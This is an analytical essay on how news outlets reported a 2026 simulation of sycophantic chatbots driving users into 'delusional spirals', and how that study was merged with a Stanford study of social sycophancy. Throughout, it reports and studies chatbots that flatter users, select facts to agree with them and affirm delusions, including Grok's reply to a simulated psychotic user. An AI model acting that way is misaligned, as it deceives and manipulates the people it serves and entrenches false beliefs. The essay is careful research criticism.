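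A company could know about such a side effect and tolerate it. Finding out whether one did would take evidence about its decisions, such as internal documents or testimony, which a simulation of an imaginary bot can't provide. Mollick's criticism, as Blockchain.News summarised it, is decisive on this point. The complaint that the model is "stylized" carries less weight against the paper itself, because the researchers set out to isolate one mechanism, and a stylised model does that by leaving out most of the situation. The criticism rules out any claim to have proved something about ChatGPT, but it does not refute the counterexample.

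### "Even perfectly rational users"

Many reports stressed that the simulated user was perfectly rational. Dominguez described someone with "zero cognitive bias", and the United Nations University article described a person who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation". Perfect rationality does not guarantee that immunity, because an ideal Bayesian can reason correctly from false assumptions. The most dramatic results depend on the naive user's mistaken belief that the bot is impartial. Batista and Griffiths state this condition explicitly in their own analysis, where a rational reasoner is misled if she wrongly assumes that the chatbot draws its examples from the true distribution.

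The mistake matters because a user who correctly understands an impartial bot becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. With such a bot, 40% of reports are alarming and multiply her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. The other 60% are reassuring and multiply them by two thirds. The average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so her average odds across many conversations stay at the starting 1 to 1. Suppose each conversation stops if the odds reach 99 to 1, which is 99% confidence. If more than one conversation in 99 got that far, those conversations alone would push the average above 1.

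This limit does not hold for the naive user when the bot flatters her, because reports no longer arrive in the proportions she assumes. A version of it still holds for the informed user, who knows how the bot chooses its replies and starts out treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely. So her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all those rates, cannot exceed about 1%, though it can be higher at some rates if it is lower at others. This fits PPC Land's observation that the paper's charts for informed users need a scale that runs only to 0.015.

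The informed user is the fairer test of the claim about "even perfectly rational users", and the claim holds for her in a weaker sense than most readers would have imagined. Flattery raises her risk above the impartial baseline at some sycophancy rates, even though she knows the bot's strategy. The authors are right to emphasise this surprising result. But her risk stays close to the error rate anyone accepts by acting on 99% confidence. The risk climbs to one half only for a user who trusts the bot too much.

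Real people may well trust chatbots too much. Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 participants, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. Most people guess something like "increases by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with only 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour. The result suggests that people often fail to correct for the way a chatbot chooses its examples, though a short number puzzle is very different from a delusion. The naive user's mistake is realistic, even if it is misleading to call somebody who makes it "perfectly rational".

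### Whether real people must fare worse

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal Bayesian as "a theoretical upper bound" on human robustness, and conclude only that delusional spirals in humans should not be surprising. The Decoder turned this into a prediction that "real people should be expected to fare worse".

The prediction is reasonable for someone who wants to learn from the chatbot, makes the same assumptions about it as the ideal user, and differs from her only in being more credulous. That person might remember agreement better than disagreement, or believe a claim because it is flattering. These habits would add to the risk already in the simulation.

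Other departures from ideal reasoning reduce the risk. A report that would multiply a naive user's odds by 1.5 might multiply a more stubborn person's by only about 1.22. That person would need a lead of 23 alarming reports to reach 99% confidence, compared with 12 for the naive user. By the model's standards, the stubborn person responds too little to the evidence, as does someone who distrusts the chatbot and ignores it altogether, and this error protects them both. An ideal Bayesian with correct assumptions makes the best use of evidence overall but doesn't necessarily have the lowest risk of one particular harm.

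*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the prediction. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with somebody else, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used it than among those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

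Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot still raised useful points that people had overlooked. People may also have learned to "decode" flattery, much as an employer discounts excellent grades from a school where everybody gets them. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit largely disappeared, but even then the chatbot did not push choices further apart than having no chatbot. Flattery pushed in the direction the simulation predicts, but useful information outweighed it. The experiment shows that a flattering chatbot need not leave people worse off than having no chatbot. However, it tested only short conversations about set tasks, and an average effect could hide a few people who react very badly, so it can't rule out delusional spirals over weeks of conversation.

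An experiment with warned users better supports the authors' pessimism. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The statistical uncertainty leaves room for a small benefit. Unlike the simulated informed user, these participants became more suspicious without clearly giving the bot's replies less weight. That kind of weakness would make real people fare worse than the ideal user in the simulation.

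Real transcripts also contain evidence of the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) statistically analyses conversations in which many users came to believe that a chatbot was sentient or that they had found a grand scientific theory. Users supported delusional claims in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. A model in which each side influences the other fitted the conversations significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. Because the sample consists of conversations in which delusions had already appeared, it cannot show how likely an ordinary user is to develop one.

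## How the April reports handled the figures and the two safeguards

Few of the spring reports printed the paper's numerical results. The Decoder gave the rate of spirals when the bot always flatters, the effect of a 10% sycophancy rate, and the number of conversations. Most of the others described the danger in phrases such as "extremely confident" or "a lot". The two safeguards, making chatbots truthful and warning users, received more attention, but the reports differed on whether they help.

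| Outlet | Numbers from the simulation | Chatbot that reports only truths | User warned about flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Half deluded at 100% sycophancy; significant rise at 10%; 10,000 conversations per rate | Reduces the risk without ending it | Reduces the risk without ending it |
| The Asia Business Daily | None | Reduces the rate | Reduces the rate, but knowledge makes people "more vulnerable" to selected facts |
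| Shahid | None | "Helped, but did not stop the problem" | "Still affected"; no benefit mentioned |
| IBTimes UK | None | Problem "still happened a lot" | Problem "still happened a lot" |
| Blaze Media | None | Taken to mean "too much truth" | "Unfortunate outcomes" |
| Dominguez | Deluded "every time the model ran" | Headline: nothing being done "will work" | Headline: nothing being done "will work" |
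| Asianet Newsable | 10,000 simulations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gujarat Samachar | "Thousands of interactions" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Inshorts' short item *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users* included neither the simulation's figures nor the safeguards. Its only number, 300 hours, comes from a real user's story.

### The other half at full sycophancy

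The 50% figure is the share of naive users who become sure of a falsehood about vaccines when their bot always flatters them and can invent evidence. The other half become just as sure of the truth. Chandra and colleagues call both groups "deluded" because neither has learned anything about the subject.

The Decoder was the only one of these reports to print the 50% figure, and it came closest to saying what happened to the other half of users. It described the results as strongly polarised and said that some users "quickly learned the truth". That wording fits the paper's chart of ten conversations with a bot that flatters 80% of the time, since the bot still passes on some honest evidence. A bot that flatters 100% of the time gives users nothing to learn from, so those who end up right are just lucky. The flattery makes them as certain of the truth as the others are of the falsehood, but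 a reader told only that half were deluded might imagine that the rest had resisted it.

Full sycophancy is also an extreme setting. The paper charts the rates at lower settings but hardly mentions them in its text. The table shows upper limits on these rates for the naive user, calculated from the model's rules. Each limit is her chance of reaching the lead of twelve alarming reports that takes her past 99% if the conversation never ended. The paper's simulations stop after 100 rounds, so their rates cannot be higher.

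| Sycophancy rate | Bot that can invent evidence | Bot that reports only truths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

### One flattering reply in ten

The Decoder reported that catastrophic spirals were "significantly more common than the baseline" even when the bot flattered only 10% of the time. This is accurate, but "significantly" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that the difference is too large to attribute to chance. With 10,000 conversations at each setting and a baseline below 0.8%, a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point would be statistically significant. The actual rise may be larger, but the rate cannot exceed about 3.3%, so at least 96 in 100 naive users would avoid a catastrophic spiral.

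Asianet Newsable turned this into a much stronger claim, that a little agreement was enough to make the simulated user "extremely confident in wrong ideas". A little flattery makes a rare outcome more likely, but it does not make the typical user extremely confident of a falsehood. Asianet's description of the experiment doesn't support the claim either, because the preceding sentence says the simulated person talked to an AI "that always agreed". The researchers did simulate such a bot, but those simulations don't show what a small amount of agreement does.

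The mistake may come from the paper's discussion, where the authors warn that "even a very slight increase" in the rate of catastrophic spirals could be dangerous at scale. This refers to the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Asianet repeated the warning but left out the safeguards, so its readers could not tell which risk it referred to.

Asianet also gave 10,000 as the total number of simulations, but that is the number of conversations at each sycophancy rate. The researchers tested eleven rates, so they ran 110,000 conversations for each pairing of user and flattering bot. More simulations make the estimates more precise but don't make the simulated user more realistic.

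### Whether the safeguards help

Both safeguards lower the risk in the simulation, and the authors call each "valuable" but say neither is a complete cure. The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily reported both the benefit and the limits. Shahid reported both for truthful chatbots, but wrote only that users who knew about the bias "were still affected", so a reader could easily conclude that warnings had made no difference.

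IBTimes UK wrote that with either safeguard "the problem still happened a lot". That is debatable for a naive user talking to a truthful bot. If the bot flatters in every round, restricting it to facts cuts her risk from 50% to at most about 15%, a large improvement that still leaves a substantial risk. The claim is wrong for warned users. The paper's charts for them end at 1.5%, so if a bot that can invent evidence flatters in every round, a warning reduces the risk by a factor of more than 30.

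In the model, the warning is the stronger safeguard, although Shahid's wording suggests the opposite. One reason is that the simulated warning conveys far more than a real one could. The warned user knows exactly how the bot chooses its flattering replies and how often each kind of evidence turns up, and she calculates perfectly. The only thing she doesn't know about the bot is how often it flatters. A banner saying that a chatbot may be too agreeable gives a real person almost none of this information, and the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no reliable effect on how people judged their own conduct.

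Dominguez made the strongest claim, in a headline that ended "And Nothing Being Done About It Will Work." The newsletter's description of its screenshot of the abstract was more accurate, stating that the two remedies "both failed to eliminate the risk". That is a much weaker claim, because a remedy can reduce a risk without eliminating it. According to Blockchain.News, the thread on X had already made the stronger claim that both remedies fail, though Dominguez may have reached it independently.

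### TheBlaze and "too much truth"

Edwards's essay for Blaze Media misreads the safeguards most seriously. Edwards quotes the abstract's sentence about the two remedies, one of which is "preventing chatbots from hallucinating false claims", and paraphrases it as "Too much truth, in other words". Edwards claims that too much truth leads users to research red heifers, Jekyll Island and whether the moon landing was feasible, while too little restricts innovation and curiosity.

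In the paper, the truthful bot and the impartial bot each make one true report per round. Yet a truthful bot that always flatters can raise a naive user's risk from below 0.8% to as much as 15% because of the facts it leaves out, which the paper calls "lies by omission". The remedy would be to give the user a fairer selection of facts, or all of them.

The misreading may follow from the essay's other error, counting the ideally rational user as one of the study's two tests. The essay therefore left out the truthful chatbot, and Edwards may have taken the phrase about hallucinations for a finding about truth in general. This reading also fit the essay's theme that AI engineers keep adjusting a "balance of truth".

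The misreading reverses the practical lesson, because if too much truth caused delusions, developers would have a reason to make chatbots less truthful. In the simulation, naive users are safer with a truthful sycophantic chatbot than with one that can lie. Edwards twice says the study's question is whether things can "be any other way". In the simulation they can, since an impartial chatbot almost never causes a spiral.

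### What "still vulnerable" means for a warned user

Several reports said that warned users remain vulnerable, but none said how vulnerable. The paper states no general limit on their risk, but the limit of about 1% for a user who correctly understands an impartial bot also applies to the warned user's average risk. This limit is a case of Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory which implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99 dollars.

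The warned user's odds on the false answer behave like the gambler's fortune. Each reply multiplies them by the reply's probability if vaccines are dangerous, divided by its probability if they are safe. Because vaccines are in fact safe, the average multiplier is found by weighting each possible reply by its probability if they are safe, which cancels the denominator. This leaves the probabilities of the replies if vaccines are dangerous, which add up to 1. Her odds therefore stay the same on average, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1/99.

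This limit depends on the user's initial belief, but not on the length of the conversation, the number of data points or the strength of the evidence. If she begins 80% sure that vaccines are safe, her initial odds on the falsehood are 1 to 4 and the limit falls to about 0.25%. If she begins 80% sure that they are dangerous, it rises to about 4%.

The limit applies to her average risk across all the sycophancy rates she thinks possible, so the risk at any one rate could be higher. If only the eleven tested rates were possible, and all were equally likely, the inequality alone would allow an 11% risk at one of them if the risk at the other ten were zero.

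The paper's charts rule out such an uneven result. The vertical scale on the charts for warned users ends at 0.015 for both kinds of flattering chatbot, so no plotted rate is above 1.5%.

"Still vulnerable" therefore means that fewer than 15 in 1,000 warned users have a catastrophic spiral at any sycophancy rate the researchers tested. The extra risk from flattery is smaller, because some of these users would have spiraled with an impartial bot too. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards can reduce the risk to "small increases" above the impartial baseline, but argue that these increases matter when a product has very many users. They quote a 2025 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

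The reply is sound as a general point about scale, but the model can't be used to estimate the number of people. Its rates describe a 100-round conversation about an evenly balanced question, and most chatbot use is nothing like that. The estimate would also have to count only the increase caused by flattery, because if a billion naive users each had such a conversation with an impartial bot, millions would still become 99% sure of the falsehood by chance. The Decoder repeated Altman's remark but moved it to a passage about flattery in human history, where it no longer serves as a reply to the objection that the remaining risk is small.

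### Two findings that most reports left out

One of these findings is that if the bot can invent evidence, a warned user's risk falls as the sycophancy rate rises above 60%. The other is that a sycophantic bot restricted to facts deceives warned users more often than one that can lie.

How often each bot agrees with her helps explain both findings. At the start, when she is equally likely to voice either opinion, an impartial bot agrees with her in 50% of rounds. An always-flattering bot that can lie agrees in 100%, and ten agreements in a row would make her very suspicious. An always-flattering bot that must stick to facts agrees in only 74%, because sometimes both of the day's facts contradict her, and so its flattery is harder to tell from honest agreement.

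A user should also give more weight to a report she knows is true than to one the bot may have invented. Suppose she has just said that vaccines are dangerous and receives an alarming report. If the bot might have made it up, her confidence should rise only from 50% to 53%. If the report must be true but the bot may have selected it, her confidence should rise to 58%, close to the 60% that a naive user would reach. An unlucky run of true reports can therefore raise her confidence more than a run of possibly invented ones.

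Among the spring reports, The Asia Business Daily came closest to giving both findings. It reported that warned users became convinced of false beliefs when the flattery was "subtle", but not that their risk falls when flattery is frequent. It got the second finding wrong. Its subheading says that people who know more about AI's risks are more vulnerable to "Fact-Based Flattery", and the article says the same about the simulated users. The paper compares two bots talking to the same informed user, whereas the article compares informed users with naive ones. Informed users spiral less often at every sycophancy rate, including with the factual bot. A reader who believed the subheading might decide it was safer not to know about sycophancy.

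The Decoder hinted at the second finding in a chart caption, writing that informed users remain vulnerable "especially" when a bot selects true information that supports them. It did not mention the decline at high rates. PPC Land reported both findings correctly in August.

### How sycophantic chatbots are in 2026

How much these rates matter in practice depends on how often real chatbots flatter users. The paper's estimate of 50% to 70% comes from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, which tested models that are now old. The sycophancy rate matters most for naive users. With a bot that can invent evidence, lowering it from 50% to 10% would reduce the upper limit on their risk from 31% to 3.3%.

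Some evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models did not automatically flatter less. Dominguez's newsletter reproduces a chart from the Stanford *Science* study of how often chatbots endorsed what users had done. People endorsed the users' actions 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 52 points above the human rate, compared with 53 for its predecessor, GPT-4o. This measure differs from the paper's sycophancy rate, because a chatbot may endorse an action for reasons other than flattery.

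According to *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋* (張, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, OpenAI announced in October that its newest ChatGPT models were markedly less likely to accommodate users too readily. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the new models followed OpenAI's safety policy 99% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. 張 points out that these figures come from the company's own tests. They also measure compliance with a safety policy, and a chatbot could handle a crisis correctly while still agreeing with a user's theory about physics.

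Other researchers have directly tested how chatbots respond to delusions. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on an April preprint from City University of New York and King's College London in which researchers had five models talk to a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered in the user's dreamlike style and said that "slipping is the point". Such a test can reveal dangerous replies, but it does not measure how often a chatbot flatters people in general, because the simulated user is already unwell.

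The most recent evidence suggests that a single rate may not describe a chatbot well. In November, Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated delusional users. In conversation, the chatbots affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them in isolation. When told to be honest, a model disagreed openly, but it went back to agreeing within a few turns after the user resumed the original line. The samples were small, and Luthra ran most of the tests on one model.

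Luthra's best explanation, still untested, is that a chatbot's earlier agreement makes it more likely to agree again. The MIT and University of Washington simulation doesn't include this effect, because its bot flatters with the same probability in every round. If Luthra is right, short tests like those behind the 50% to 70% estimate could miss much of the flattery that builds up in long conversations, the kind in which people have reported delusional spirals.

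## How the paper was merged with a Stanford study of real users

Some reporters covered the MIT and University of Washington preprint together with a Stanford study of sycophantic chatbots that *Science* published on 26 March. By 7 April, Inshorts was describing the two as one joint study. The preprint used a simulation with no real users, while the Stanford study had more than 2,400. The two teams also measured different things, and the Stanford results support only part of what the simulation describes.

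### What the Stanford researchers measured

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call "social sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. They note that earlier researchers had mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", Cheng and colleagues count the reply as sycophantic because it approves of the user, even though it contradicts the user's statement. A flattering bot in the MIT and University of Washington simulation would instead agree that the user had done something wrong.

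The Stanford team sent 11,587 prompts to 11 language models. The prompts came from three collections:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either on Reddit or in advice columns.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's verdict was that they were.
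- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a new piece of work.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an October 2025 preprint of the same study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, names the models the team tested between March and August 2025. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

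The main measure, the "action endorsement rate", is the share of replies that approve of what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove. This excludes neutral replies and hints of approval, which together made up the majority. For a typical model, the rate on advice requests was based on 885 of the 3,027 replies, and the rate on harmful actions on 1,432 of 6,560. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that other ways of counting, including ones that use all the replies, show the same pattern.

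### What the 49% compares

According to the abstract in *Science*, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The wording is easy to misread because it usually means a relative increase. On the advice requests, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would give only 58%.

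On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human figure was 0%, because the researchers had chosen only posts where the forum judged the user to be in the wrong. On the harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%, and the main article gives no human rate for comparison. The three results average 48.7%, which is probably where the 49% comes from. That figure must be in percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. It is therefore the average gap between how often chatbots and people approved of users' conduct, mostly in personal matters.

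The Reddit result is the weakest of the three as evidence of flattery. According to the preprint, the team told the models to answer these posts with only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for guilty and not guilty. A model answering at random would have found about half of the users not guilty, so the 51% alone isn't enough to tell flattery from poor judgment of quarrels. The advice requests are better evidence because the study compared chatbots' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

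### The experiments with people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, participants chatted with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

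| Experiment | Participants | Task | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair the relationship, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of reply | 804 | Read one reply, in a warm or a machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Source of reply | 801 | Read one reply, presented as coming from a person or from an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat | 800 | Discuss a real conflict for eight rounds | 25% higher | 10% lower |

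The percentages compare the average ratings of participants who got approving replies with those of participants who got disapproving ones. In the live chats, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and half a point for willingness to make amends, which included apologising. In letters to the other person in the conflict, three quarters of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

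In the live chats, people rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy, even though it distorts people's judgement.

No group in these experiments received a neutral reply or went without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of approval with the effect of criticism, and some of it may come from a disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Asianet Newsable described the comparison group's responses as "normal", although they were critical. It also wrote that all 2,400 participants had shared personal conflicts, when only 800 had.

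The Stanford team asked participants how right they had been in a quarrel. It did not measure delusions or test whether participants became surer of a false claim about the world. It also recorded their intentions soon after one reply or one short chat, so the results can't show the effects of weeks of conversation. The article mentions delusions as background, describing them as a harm linked to sycophancy in earlier incidents.

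### From two studies to one

The Decoder made clear that the simulation and the study of real people were separate work by different teams. Its article is about the simulation and mentions the other study in a couple of sentences, as a "study with real people published in Science" that "backs this up".

The text on TelecomLive also refers to "two major studies", but combines them into a single warning that agreeable chatbots could push users into a "delusion spiral" that reinforces false beliefs and reduces personal accountability. The spiral comes from the MIT and University of Washington paper, while the loss of accountability comes from the Stanford experiments, in which no spiral took place.

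Asianet Newsable went further, writing that researchers from MIT and Stanford had found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to be overly agreeable, though only the Stanford team had tested them. It introduced "recent studies", then reported what "the study" showed. After describing how small doubts grow over time into strong false beliefs, it continued, "According to Stanford researchers, this cycle can make people less likely to apologize". The Stanford researchers had found that people became less willing to apologise after a single approving reply, and had not studied any such cycle. Further down, Asianet described the two projects under separate headings, so an attentive reader could still have told them apart.

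Inshorts condensed Asianet's article into a few lines about "a joint MIT and Stanford study", but the two papers are separate and have no author in common. MIT's partner was the University of Washington, and the Stanford team included Pranav Khadpe of Carnegie Mellon University. *Science* received the Stanford manuscript in October 2025 and accepted it on 2 February 2026, 20 days before the MIT and University of Washington preprint appeared. The closest connection seems to be that both papers cite 2025 work by Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner on feedback loops between people and AI. Max Kleiman-Weiner also co-wrote the MIT and University of Washington paper.

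### How "wrong" changed its meaning

Reports gave the Stanford percentages different meanings. In the *Science* article, they describe how often the models approved of someone's conduct. The journal's editor simplified this in a summary printed with the article, writing that the models' responses were "nearly 50% more sycophantic than humans'". Asianet wrote that "every AI" agreed with users about 49% more often, presenting an average as a result for each model.

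The bigger change was to the meaning of "wrong". The Reddit users had asked whether they had behaved badly, and the forum thought they had. Asianet reported that chatbots agree "more than half the time" when users "ask questions or share opinions that are clearly wrong", which replaces bad behavior with mistaken opinions. The figure then looks like a measurement of how often chatbots support false beliefs. The simulation needs a real-world measurement of this, but Cheng and colleagues deliberately did not make one.

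With that substitution, the two papers seem to fit together. One appears to show that chatbots endorse falsehoods half the time, and the other that such endorsement drives people to delusion. The summary in the OECD's incident monitor combines the two claims in this way, without the percentages. It states that chatbots "excessively agree with users, reinforcing false or harmful beliefs", and that the resulting spiral increases "confidence in misinformation".

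### Whether the Stanford results confirm the simulation

The United Nations University article links the two papers most strongly, treating the MIT paper as proof of the mechanism and the Stanford paper as "the empirical confirmation" that the harm is happening to ordinary people. It cites the *Science* version of the Stanford paper but gives figures from the older preprint: 50% instead of 49%, two experiments instead of three, and 1,604 participants instead of 2,405. The preprint did not include the experiment on the source of the reply.

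The article also overstates the Reddit test by calling the forum's verdicts unanimous. The researchers took each verdict from the top comment, so many other commenters may have disagreed. The article adds that when the models sided with these users, they rarely said so bluntly and instead used "objective-sounding" language. If the models could reply only with an abbreviation, that can't describe the answers behind the 51%.

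The Stanford study supports some of the simulation's assumptions. A spiral requires a chatbot that often backs the user, and the models tested backed users far more often than people did. It also requires a user who grows more confident when the chatbot backs her, and participants who got approval were surer of themselves than those who got criticism.

The evidence is strongest that real users make the mistake that leaves the simulated naive user so vulnerable, which is believing that the bot is impartial. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they used such language about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. In the experiment on the source of the reply, approval had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, which is how an ideal Bayesian would also respond.

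The simulated user always talks for 100 rounds, whether or not she enjoys it, so the simulation leaves out the wish to return. If real people return more readily to a chatbot that approves of them, those who are flattered most may also have the longest conversations. However, the Stanford researchers asked only about intentions and did not observe whether anyone went back.

The feedback loop remains untested. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings after the conversation, so they did not record whether a belief grew stronger from round to round. Eight rounds would have been too few for a catastrophic spiral even in the model. A naive user who heard an alarming report in every round would reach odds of 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. This equals 96% confidence, which is below the 99% threshold.

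It is also unclear how far a result about quarrels applies to beliefs about facts. Most people want to think well of their own conduct, and in a quarrel they may have nothing to check the chatbot's opinion against. A claim about vaccines or physics is easier to look up. Flattery also may not always strengthen what a person already thinks. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings.

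The Decoder's claim is narrower than the United Nations University's, but it says the Stanford study "backs this up" straight after describing Eugene Torres, who recognised that his chatbot was flattering him and was still manipulated. The Stanford participants are poor evidence that people can be manipulated despite recognising flattery, because many of them seem not to have recognised it.

The Decoder also credits the *Science* study with showing "ineffective countermeasures". The researchers did find that a machine-like tone made no difference to how people judged the conflict. Nor did telling them that the reply came from an AI, though they trusted it less than a reply they believed a person had written. But the simulation tested two other safeguards. One of them was teaching people about sycophancy, which Cheng and colleagues suggest "could recalibrate trust". The warning banner that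 Ibrahim and colleagues tested is much closer to that safeguard than the tone or the AI label is.

### The entry in the OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's monitor lists the coverage as an "AI Incident" with death among the harms, and its AI-generated justification relies on merging the two studies. The justification lists "psychological harm (delusional spiraling)" and "social harm (reduced conflict resolution)", and cites "empirical studies" as support for the chatbots' role in causing both. The first harm comes from the simulation. Only the second, from the Stanford study, was found in experiments with people, and even that harm was a lower rating on a questionnaire.

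The entry's summary adds that the spiral has led "in some cases" to suicides. Neither team recorded a suicide, but both papers mention earlier reports of deaths or suicides linked to chatbots, and Chandra and colleagues cite five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. A news story that repeated this background could have led the software to list death. The justification refers to "the article" in the singular, which suggests that the software classified a single news report and did not process either paper.

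The deaths in those reports are serious, and the monitor could reasonably list the individual cases as incidents. But a simulation and a set of experiments are research about a harm. The entry mentions two other labels, "hazard" and "complementary information", and the second seems to fit such research better than "incident" does.

### Other research with similar names

Several other papers on related subjects circulated in the same weeks, and some would have been easy to mistake for one of these two.

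Another Stanford-led study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), is the most confusing. It analysed real conversations from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Myra Cheng, the lead author of the *Science* study, also co-wrote it. Some of the transcripts came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite the same organisation's count of almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling.

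The logs contain 391,562 messages. Moore and colleagues wrote descriptions of 28 user and chatbot behaviors and had a Google model check every message against them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. The model found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and claims or suggestions that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages.

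This project examines delusions and long conversations, which the *Science* study does not. But it has no comparison group, and the researchers sought out people who had already come to harm. They say their sample isn't representative. The project therefore can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions, or whether these users would have developed them anyway.

When Dupré reported on the chat logs on 20 March, Jared Moore told her, "Our previous work was in simulation". He meant an earlier Stanford study of how therapy chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis. Readers who also knew of the MIT and University of Washington paper could easily have thought he meant that one.

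Stanford's own publicity later used almost the same vocabulary as the simulation paper. Its institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, published *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) on 20 April, and the main university news site republished it as *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*. Both versions refer to transcripts of 19 conversations, but the study covered 4,761 conversations from 19 users. These articles came out too late to have caused the "joint study" error. Because of them, though, a reader who later looked for a Stanford study of delusional spirals would probably find the chat logs rather than the experiments that Asianet and Inshorts had reported.

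On 2 April, the day at least four outlets covered the simulation of an ideal Bayesian user, the environmental news site The Cool Down reported on a different MIT simulation study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 18 reported cases of harm involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide, and used GPT-5 to turn them into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They then played each scenario to four real language models, one message at a time, as the simulated user's condition worsened.

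Another model rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues were testing how chatbots treat people in crisis, and their users followed a script, so the chatbot's replies could not change what the user believed or wrote next. Chandra and colleagues study only that influence, and both their user and their bot are imaginary.

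The other paper in Gujarat Samachar's article of 4 April has even less to do with flattery. The newspaper named no authors, but the paper is almost certainly *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a February working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026). The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and MIT's centre on inequality and the future of work both circulated it without peer review.

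Acemoglu and colleagues model a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and specific knowledge of one's own situation. When people make the effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge. AI that gives good personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. If people cut back on it readily enough, and the advice is accurate enough, the general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still receives high-quality advice.

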